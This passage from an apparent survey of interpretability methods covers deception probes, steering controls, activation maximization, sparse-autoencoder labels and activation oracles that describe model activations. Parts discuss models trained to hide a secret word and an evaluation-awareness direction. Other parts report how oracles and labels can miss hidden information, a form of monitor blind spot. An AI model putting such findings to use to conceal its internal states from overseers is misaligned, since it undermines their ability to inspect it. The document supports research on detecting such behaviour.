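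However, the probes do respond to some extent to the kinds of deception they are named after. On test data written for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, where about 3 would be expected by chance. On one set of lies told under pressure, the probe for dishonesty under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.374 for a generic probe.

### Steering and random directions

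Researchers often support a direction's name by adding the direction to the model's activations and checking that the output changes as expected. But adding any long enough vector disrupts the model and changes its output. They need to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length, because longer vectors generally disrupt the model more.

In *CogBias* (2026), adding directions learned for several cognitive biases reduced the measured bias of two models. However, 100 random directions of equal length also reduced it, and the difference between learned and random directions was not significant in any of the eight comparisons. In the comparison with the largest gap, the learned direction changed the bias score by −0.116 and the random ones by −0.087. Without the random directions, the experiment would have looked like a successful test of the learned ones.

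The random-direction control matters most when a disturbance could easily cause the measured effect, such as a drop in some score. It matters less when the effect is specific, since a random direction is unlikely to make a model write about coffee. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered models towards ten everyday topics, including coffee, chess and dogs, and counted how often the topic appeared. Directions taken from the model's own output weights, which need no labels, worked better than probes and steering vectors. The researchers think this is probably because the probes and steering vectors had picked up spurious correlations.

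*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds of random direction. The first can point anywhere. The second is a random combination of the eight directions in which activations vary most, which makes it a fairer match for a concept direction that also lies in their span. The third is computed from the same pairs of examples as the concept direction, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random within pairs. This third kind is the closest to changing the query, but it can fail as a control because a shuffled direction may still point partly along the concept direction. If all the pairs differed by exactly the same vector, every shuffled direction would be a multiple of the concept direction.

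In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied a stricter test to 24 ordinary concepts, including cities, people, animals and objects. They scaled every direction to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. For "Paris", they measured how steering changed the log-probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo. Paris passed only if the Paris direction raised this difference, the Tokyo direction lowered it, and random directions did neither.

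In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed when the layer and steering strength were chosen on other concepts. When they were picked by hand, the pass rate varied from 25% to 88% across models. Steering was stronger for cities, people and objects than for abstractions.

Mathematical concepts did much worse in Gangloff's experiments. Subtracting a concept's direction lowered a judge's rating of how much the text was about that concept by 0.18, but subtracting random directions lowered it by 0.11, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the concept's direction.

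Comparing a concept direction with random directions controls for the general effect of disturbing the model, but not for a component that related concepts share. For example, a "Paris" direction that represented only "city" could make a model mention cities more than any random direction does. Comparing the direction's effects on "Paris" and "Tokyo" reveals this, because such a direction would raise the model's scores for both names by about the same amount.

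A direction can also steer a model without reliably detecting the concept it is named after. In the study by Donnelly and colleagues, the direction that scored 0.931 on BBH had a median AUROC of 0.485 across the four benchmarks. But adding it raised the rate of section signs on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the other way lowered the rate to 0.2%. Disturbance alone would probably not produce these opposite effects, so the direction influences what the model treats as an evaluation, even though it does not reliably show when the model has recognized one.

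## Do pictures and labels made for a neuron depend on that neuron?

Pictures and labels made for a neuron usually do depend on that neuron, much more than Guided Backpropagation heatmaps depend on the class. But two neurons that behave differently can still get the same picture or label. Separately, the scores researchers use to judge labels can be nearly the same for an untrained model as for a trained one, even though the labels differ.

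### Making a picture from noise

The usual way to visualize a neuron is activation maximization. Researchers start with an image of random noise, compute how the neuron's activation changes with each pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeat. With no other constraint, the result tends to look like noise to people, so they subtract a penalty for unnatural images. The procedure then looks for the image x that maximizes

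a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

DeconvNet images barely depend on the neuron because they rely on a record of the forward pass on one photograph. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, activation maximization avoids this because it starts from noise, so no chosen photograph determines the record, and because the record changes at every step as the image changes.

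The penalty, however, is the same for every neuron. Suppose an image has two pixels, and R(x) is half the squared distance from an average natural image, (1, 1). One neuron's activation equals the first pixel and another's equals the second. The best image is then the average image plus the neuron's weights divided by λ:

| λ | Picture for first neuron | Picture for second neuron | Cosine similarity |
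|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (11, 1) | (1, 11) | 0.18 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 10 | (1.1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | 0.995 |

A strong penalty makes both pictures look like the average image. Some versions instead search only among images that a generative network can produce, which can have the same effect. If that network produces only images of dogs, the picture for every neuron will show a dog.

### Networks built to mislead

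Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualization method unreliable if two neurons can have the same picture but behave differently on relevant data. They built networks that show this in two ways.

The first uses a small circuit. Let F be a neuron that responds to feathers, D a neuron that responds to donuts, and E a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during activation maximization. For a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

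B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximization, C is zero and A equals D. So neuron A responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1 and gave each one the picture of a neuron 100 places away. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

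The second way needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that activation maximization usually reaches much higher activations than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 that stays at zero for photographs and becomes large only when the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

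These pictures correctly show what excites the units most, because the added terms are part of the network. They are wrong only about what the units respond to in photographs, which is what people usually want to know.

### Ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They made pictures for the classes in its last layer, then compared how these pictures and photographs activated earlier layers. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs of different classes. The pictures scored about 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

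So the network processes these pictures very differently from photographs, but pictures for different classes may still differ from each other. A test of query sensitivity would check whether the picture for "cat" causes activations closer to those of cat photographs than to those of pizza photographs.

They also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a neuron's extremes. For example, suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰⁰, where x is a single brightness value between 0 and 1. Both functions are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is about 0.00003.

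The theorem assumes the user knows which inputs give a neuron's lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. For any rule that predicts the neuron's other activations from this visualization, the largest error is at least half the neuron's range for some neuron with the same visualization. Always guessing the midpoint of the range would do as well. This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and even for functions that can only increase. The user can predict the other activations exactly for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

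The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained neurons share a picture but behave differently. There may be no recent measurement of this in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

### From examples to a label

Automatic labelling, now common for language models, also uses real examples. Researchers run a model over a large collection of text and pick the passages that activate a neuron most. A language model reads these passages and writes a short label. Another language model then uses the label to predict which new passages activate the neuron, and the accuracy of these predictions is the label's score.

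Most of this work now labels the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores each feature's direction. Large SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

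The neuron or feature affects its label only through the choice of passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that such labels describe what the passages have in common, not what the feature represents. They propose a verbalizer that receives the feature's direction instead of the passages.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activate a neuron can follow a different pattern in each dataset. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a business card.

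Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. These are the percentages of sets in which both found one:

| Sentences | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 82% |
| Random | 14% |

A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions of activation space, so a neuron's pattern can change from one dataset to another. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four.

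Some of a neuron's meaning did carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often particular words occur as a neuron's activation increases. For 7.4% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency steadily rose or fell in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. In about four fifths of those pairs, it moved in the same direction in both, compared with the half we would expect if nothing carried over.

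*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces the problem by drawing examples from a more varied collection and studying only neurons that predict a particular next token. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations of an SAE feature and test them on new text, partly because a single label can miss some patterns the feature responds to.

### One label for many features

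The reverse problem is that many features can share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that people had labelled in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared theirs with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. McCann estimates that someone who knows a feature's label still has, in effect, about seven features to choose from.

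This sharing is partly legitimate. Features in different layers may do the same job, and the most common labels mostly concern singular and plural, so this collection probably covers a narrow range of topics. But the notes on the "plural nouns" features record differences that the label leaves out. For example, some respond mainly in algebra or in scientific text. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive but did not test any.

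Larger SAEs make shared labels more likely because they split features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions a "San Francisco" feature that became two features in a larger SAE and eleven in an even larger one. The researchers took five coffee features from a single SAE and used each feature's description to choose words that should activate it. They concluded from the resulting activations that descriptions are a poor way to tell such features apart.

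*SAEExplainer* (2026) checks more directly whether features with very different directions get labels with similar meanings, using 2,000 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Labels on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, tended to be broader than those from the paper's own labelling model, which was trained to be more specific.

### Why a high score allows shared labels

Suppose a feature is active in 1% of passages, all about plural animals, and its label is "plural nouns", which fits those passages and another 10% of the collection. A typical test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The label is right for all of the first 50 and about 45 of the others, so it scores 95%. But in the whole collection, only one in eleven passages that fit the label activates the feature. Eleven features could each be active in a different eleventh of those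 passages, and the same label would score 95% for every one of them.

A high average score rules out the most extreme failure, in which every feature gets the same label, because a label like "plural nouns" would score no better than chance for a feature that responds to computer code. High scores are therefore evidence that labels depend on a feature's general topic, but not that they distinguish the feature from similar ones.

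*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a neuron that responds to pets to illustrate how the choice of score matters. The example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
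| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score is equally high for "pet" and "animal", and the second is equally high for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only the third, which divides the number of pictures in both sets by the number in either, is highest for the right label alone. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores by making the correct labels too narrow or too broad, for example by randomly deleting half of the places where a concept occurs. Only five scores passed both tests. Scores based only on the most activating examples failed, and so did scores based on a mix of top and random examples.

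McCann proposes comparing each feature with similar features. A judge sees one passage that activates only the feature and another that activates only a similar one, and uses the label to decide which is which. A label that fits both passages equally well scores about 0.5.

### Labels for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the weight-randomization test to these scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

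- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

Llama-3.1-70B labeled a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in new passages matched the labels. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider in the smallest models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

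These are examples of individual features and their labels, slightly shortened:

| Model | Word in the top passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Development" | Economic concepts, development and business |
| Before training | "papers" | "Papers" as written documents |
| Random, trained embeddings | "small" | Adjectives describing size |
| Random, all weights | "Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |

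The labels differ between features even in random models, so the method does not return the same output for every query. The score, however, stays the same. The last label also makes a feature that responds to part of a name sound like an abstract concept, since the feature's top passages were about Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomized models, where most features responded to one or a few tokens. This is probably because a random model still gives each token a consistent vector, and its random layers preserve enough of that consistency for an SAE to find. The control removes the consistency, which would explain its poor scores.

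### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model intact and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In the first version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed what activates each feature.

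Besides label accuracy, they measured sparse probing (how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment) and causal editing. An edit succeeds if, for example, it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people there speak. The random baselines reached 0.87 on labels, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

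No single baseline achieved all three. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The strong label score came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting value from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a learned direction to 0.31, but it lowered the causal editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. The editing score therefore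 depends little on how far the directions can move.

For labels, the random encoder is a more relevant control than the soft-frozen decoder. A label describes when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn this when the decoder is soft-frozen. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. So label scores fall when the activation patterns are random, although a substantial minority of features still look interpretable.

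"Match" is also too strong for some of the other comparisons. Over three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30. But the gaps in probing and editing were often small, which makes it hard to use these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

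Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while the fourth recovered 43%.

### What defenders of SAEs reply

Defenders of SAEs mostly blame the way features are scored. In an online discussion of the results for random transformers, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant agrees with Leo Gao, who has led work on scaling SAEs. Gao blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real ones. Another participant points out that single-token features are the easiest to label and predict, which would explain the high scores. The same participant adds that an SAE trained on a random transformer would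 not find certain features that depend on a token's position.

Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model. When the weights were random, many features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that label scores distinguished trained from random models in that experiment. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

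Both groups of critics accept much of this reply. Heap and colleagues say their result does not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not SAEs.

The point about single tokens is a weaker reply to Korznikov and colleagues, because their SAEs all used activations from a trained model. The experiment with BERT suggests another explanation for the random encoder. If similar texts have similar activations, even a random direction will pick out passages that have something in common, and a language model can often describe what they share. The label may then describe the passages accurately even though the SAE never learned the feature's activation pattern.

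## Do models that describe activations in words read the activation?

Verbalizers do read activations to some extent. The best evidence is that they can name a word that a model is hiding when nothing in the text reveals it. But their output also depends on the surrounding text, their own knowledge and, for verbalizers that take questions, the wording of the question.

### How an activation oracle works

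An activation oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, called the target model. The user runs the target model on a text and saves its activations at one layer. The user then prompts the oracle with one placeholder token for each saved activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The oracles in *Activation Oracles* add each saved activation v to their own activation h at the matching placeholder, after the second layer:

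h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as h, so only the direction of v matters. Multiplying v by ten would change nothing.

Training uses about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the target model's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant takes. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The third task needs no labels, but it trains the oracle to recover text, which makes its other answers harder to interpret.

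### Two inputs that an oracle can ignore

An oracle's output depends on an activation and a question, and it should change with either one when the correct answer does. Suppose activation 1 comes from a negative film review in French and activation 2 from a positive one in English. Here are three ways to fail:

| Oracle | 1: French? | 1: Positive? | 2: French? | 2: Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
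| Correct | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Always answers "No" | No | No | No | No |
| Guesses from the question | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores the question | Repeats the French text | Repeats the French text | Repeats the English text | Repeats the English text |

The second and third oracles each get two out of four answers right, so one has to change the activation and the question separately to tell them apart.

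All three failures occur in practice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user, one oracle scored 0.50 on accuracy but 0.83 on AUROC. The AUROC uses the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If this difference is −1 for sycophantic responses and −3 for the rest, the oracle always answers "No", but the difference still separates the two groups perfectly. So this oracle did read the activation, even though its answers didn't show it.

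Researchers who tried the released oracles on safety tasks in early 2026 found an example of the second failure, in which the oracle guesses from the question. They asked an oracle what number the target model was about to give for various arithmetic problems. The oracle gave the answers "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the correct result was 138 or −8369.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the third failure in oracles they had first trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation. After two or three million training passages, these oracles ignored the question in one evaluation and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

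### Rewording the question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) kept the activations fixed and changed only the wording of the question put to the oracle. The target model, Qwen3-8B, was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is "drive", because the car has to be there to be washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. For 16 of these, Jo injected activations covering the recommendation into the oracle, so the oracle only had to recover what the model was already writing.

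| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The third question has only two possible answers, and an oracle that always chose "walk" would score 16 out of 16. To check for this, Jo asked the oracle about activations from unrelated texts, and it answered "drive" 19 times out of 23. So the 11 correct answers reflect something in the activations.

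It is less clear what the oracle's answers reflect. Just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the target model leans towards walking by default and occasionally switches to driving late. But the oracle is a copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answers "walk", so it could recover the topic from the activations and then solve the puzzle itself, with the same result. The samples are also small, as Jo acknowledges.

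Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared free answers with a method that scores each of 20 candidate words and picks the most likely. The candidate list raised accuracy for all four oracles they tested and more than doubled it in the best case. They think that in free answers, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word. A wrong answer to an open question is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information.

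Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help identify correct answers. In one example, an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct and an incorrect answer. The share of 20 sampled answers that agreed was a better guide, at 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

### Recovering the text instead

Text inversion means reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering the question from the reconstruction. The answer may be right, but the user already has the text and could have given it to any language model.

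The safety tests from early 2026 checked for this. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from responses to two versions of the same problem, one complete and one missing necessary information. The tokens were identical, but the target model had read different problems. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. In another test, the researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning so that it changed course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the injected tokens.

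Many of the oracle's answers were also hard to check. Torrielli and colleagues note that about half of the free answers in these tests were too generic. Others contained made-up details. For example, when asked about a problem on arranging plates in a circle, an oracle mentioned the letters of the word "BANANA".

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers need activations at all on tasks that earlier studies had used to evaluate them, such as naming a country's currency. One verbalizer, LIT, learns to answer questions about all of a text's activations at one layer. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a prompt without any extra training. These are average accuracies over six tasks:

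| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

This means the tasks can't rule out that LIT relies on text inversion, though it doesn't prove that LIT does. Li and colleagues then showed that text inversion would be enough to match LIT's performance. They trained a model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which averaged 0.64 on the same tasks, compared with 0.61 for LIT when it read that layer.

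In other experiments, they separated the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's by training target models on biographies of fictional people. LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time when people's attributes matched the stereotypes suggested by their names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When both the people and their attributes were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six attributes.

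They also reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbalizer had learned the invented biographies. LIT's answers now matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the matches were probably lucky guesses. But the target model had never seen the invented answers, so the verbalizer must have supplied them.

The scores of 0% are harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained much about these attributes. In a later version of the experiment, a linear probe trained on the target model's activations scored only 18% to 38%. *Activation Oracles* reports recovering some biographical facts that researchers had trained into a model, so the failure may not apply to every verbalizer.

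### Words that are not in the text

The hidden-word game from Bersia and Gaintseva's probe experiment is a better test of whether an oracle reads more than the text. In the usual version, each of 20 copies of a model gives hints about a different word without saying it. Researchers give every copy the same prompts and inject the resulting activations into the oracle. An oracle that recovered only the prompt would give the same answers for every copy, so on average it could be right at most 5% of the time.

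*Activation Oracles* reports 21% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, which were right 17% to 65% of the time. These oracles therefore respond to the activation when the text and question stay the same.

The prompts matter because a hint can reveal the word. If the target model has already written that its word is green and grows on trees, an oracle could recover the hint and guess "leaf". Torrielli and colleagues avoid this by taking activations from the prompt, before the target model has written anything.

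### An oracle that learned to miss one word

Training an oracle on a model that hides a word might be expected to make it better at finding that word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found the opposite. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from different copies of Qwen3-8B, with the same training questions throughout. These are the results for target models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints:

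| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the word | Named it or came close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The percentages are averages over five kinds of prompt, including requests unrelated to the game. If each kind counts equally, the first oracle must have named the word at least 70% of the time even on the kind it did worst on, so hints in the text can't explain its success.

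The drop from 94% to 71% is a general effect of training on a fine-tuned model, and the further drop to 35% is specific to the hidden word. A plausible explanation is that the word leaves a trace in every activation the oracle is trained on. Because the trace is always there, it can't help predict which answer is right, so the oracle may learn to ignore it.

Results from a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon" fit this explanation. The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Probes could still find the low-probability word in the oracle's late layers, so the information had reached it. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more consistently than undoing it anywhere else.

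The effect was much weaker for target models trained to refuse to reveal the word, and every oracle did worse on those models. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words and one base model, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. But an oracle can fail to mention something the activation contains because of the oracle's own training.

### Gains from better training

Bauer and colleagues trained new oracles to reduce these problems. Their most effective change was to the questions. A language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. This raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They raised it to 0.435 by also using several neighbouring layers, training on text the target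 model had written itself and injecting activations more strongly.

One of their tests injects identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. They report a substantial improvement on this test. This rules out an oracle that reads only the injected tokens, but not one that recovers earlier text.

The earlier problems arose partly because the oracles were given too few activations. Asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it did better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text. Filtering for answers that agree also helps. On the hidden-word game, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, which happened for only about a fifth of the samples.

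Even so, Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder takes no question. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs a vector AR(z). Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer with

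−‖h − AR(z)‖²

so descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction earn more. The reconstructor learns at the same time to predict h from z.

Starting from plain copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

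They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each has a squared error of 0.08, so the fraction is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

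If the verbalizer wrote the same description for both activations, the reconstructor would have to return the same vector for both. Its best choice would be their mean, which would give a fraction of 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions must depend on the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also see an advantage in not asking a question. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An autoencoder's description that mentions Russian without prompting is stronger evidence.

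### Identifying an activation without describing it

A description can depend on the activation and still be false. In the example, suppose (1, 0) comes from a text about dogs and (0, 1) from a recipe, but the verbalizer writes "recipe" for the first and "dogs" for the second. The reconstructor can learn this reversed code, so the fraction of variance explained is still 0.84.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B came close to doing this. Researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another after asking Claude to make its initial summaries false. They then had a language model judge whether the statements in the final descriptions fitted the text:

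| Initial summaries | Variance explained | Statements that fit, before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. However, 92.4% of the first autoencoder's statements were also implausible, and both used much less training data than the original work, so larger autoencoders may do better.

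One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. Much of the score may therefore come from naming the current token, which the user can already see.

The same researchers found that reinforcement learning removes text that never changes. They added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A fixed sentence uses some of the description's limited space without helping the reconstructor, so this training discourages descriptions that are the same for every activation.

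*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. The second half explains what the activation does, but the reconstruction score rewards it only if it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original. A false explanation that moved the vector equally far in the same direction would score just as well.

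Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders invent details and recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes. They also report some evidence that the descriptions reflect the activation. Translating descriptions into French barely reduced the variance explained, so the information is in the meaning and not in a code hidden in the wording, though false statements would survive translation too. Deleting true statements about the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy.

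The researchers' strongest evidence comes from editing descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In another case, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of how the model would be scored changed its answers more effectively than a random vector did.

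Šekrst and Geld reply that these edits show only that the words point to a region of activation space that affects the output, not that the description is true. The model might respond to the added vector as it would to a new instruction. That is a fair objection to calling the state a belief. But if the descriptions were only arbitrary labels, there would be no reason to expect "mouse" to produce a mouse, so the edits support the descriptions more than the reconstruction score does.

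### Do descriptions follow the injected vector?

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by adding and subtracting the activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checking whether the description mentioned the expected answer, here "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions did so when the activations came from the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

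The verbalizer could have reached "queen" by association from traces of "woman". A test of this possibility used only analogies in which the activation for the third word alone never led to the answer. The combined vector still produced the answer in 77% to 82% of descriptions.

They also used hidden-word models, subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same position in the same text. The autoencoder often named the hidden word from this difference, even at positions before the user's message, where the text is the same for every model. For most models, the descriptions mentioned the model's hidden word much more often than other models' descriptions did. The main exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which came up often for every model. Without the comparison across models, these two words would have looked like two of the autoencoder's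 best results.

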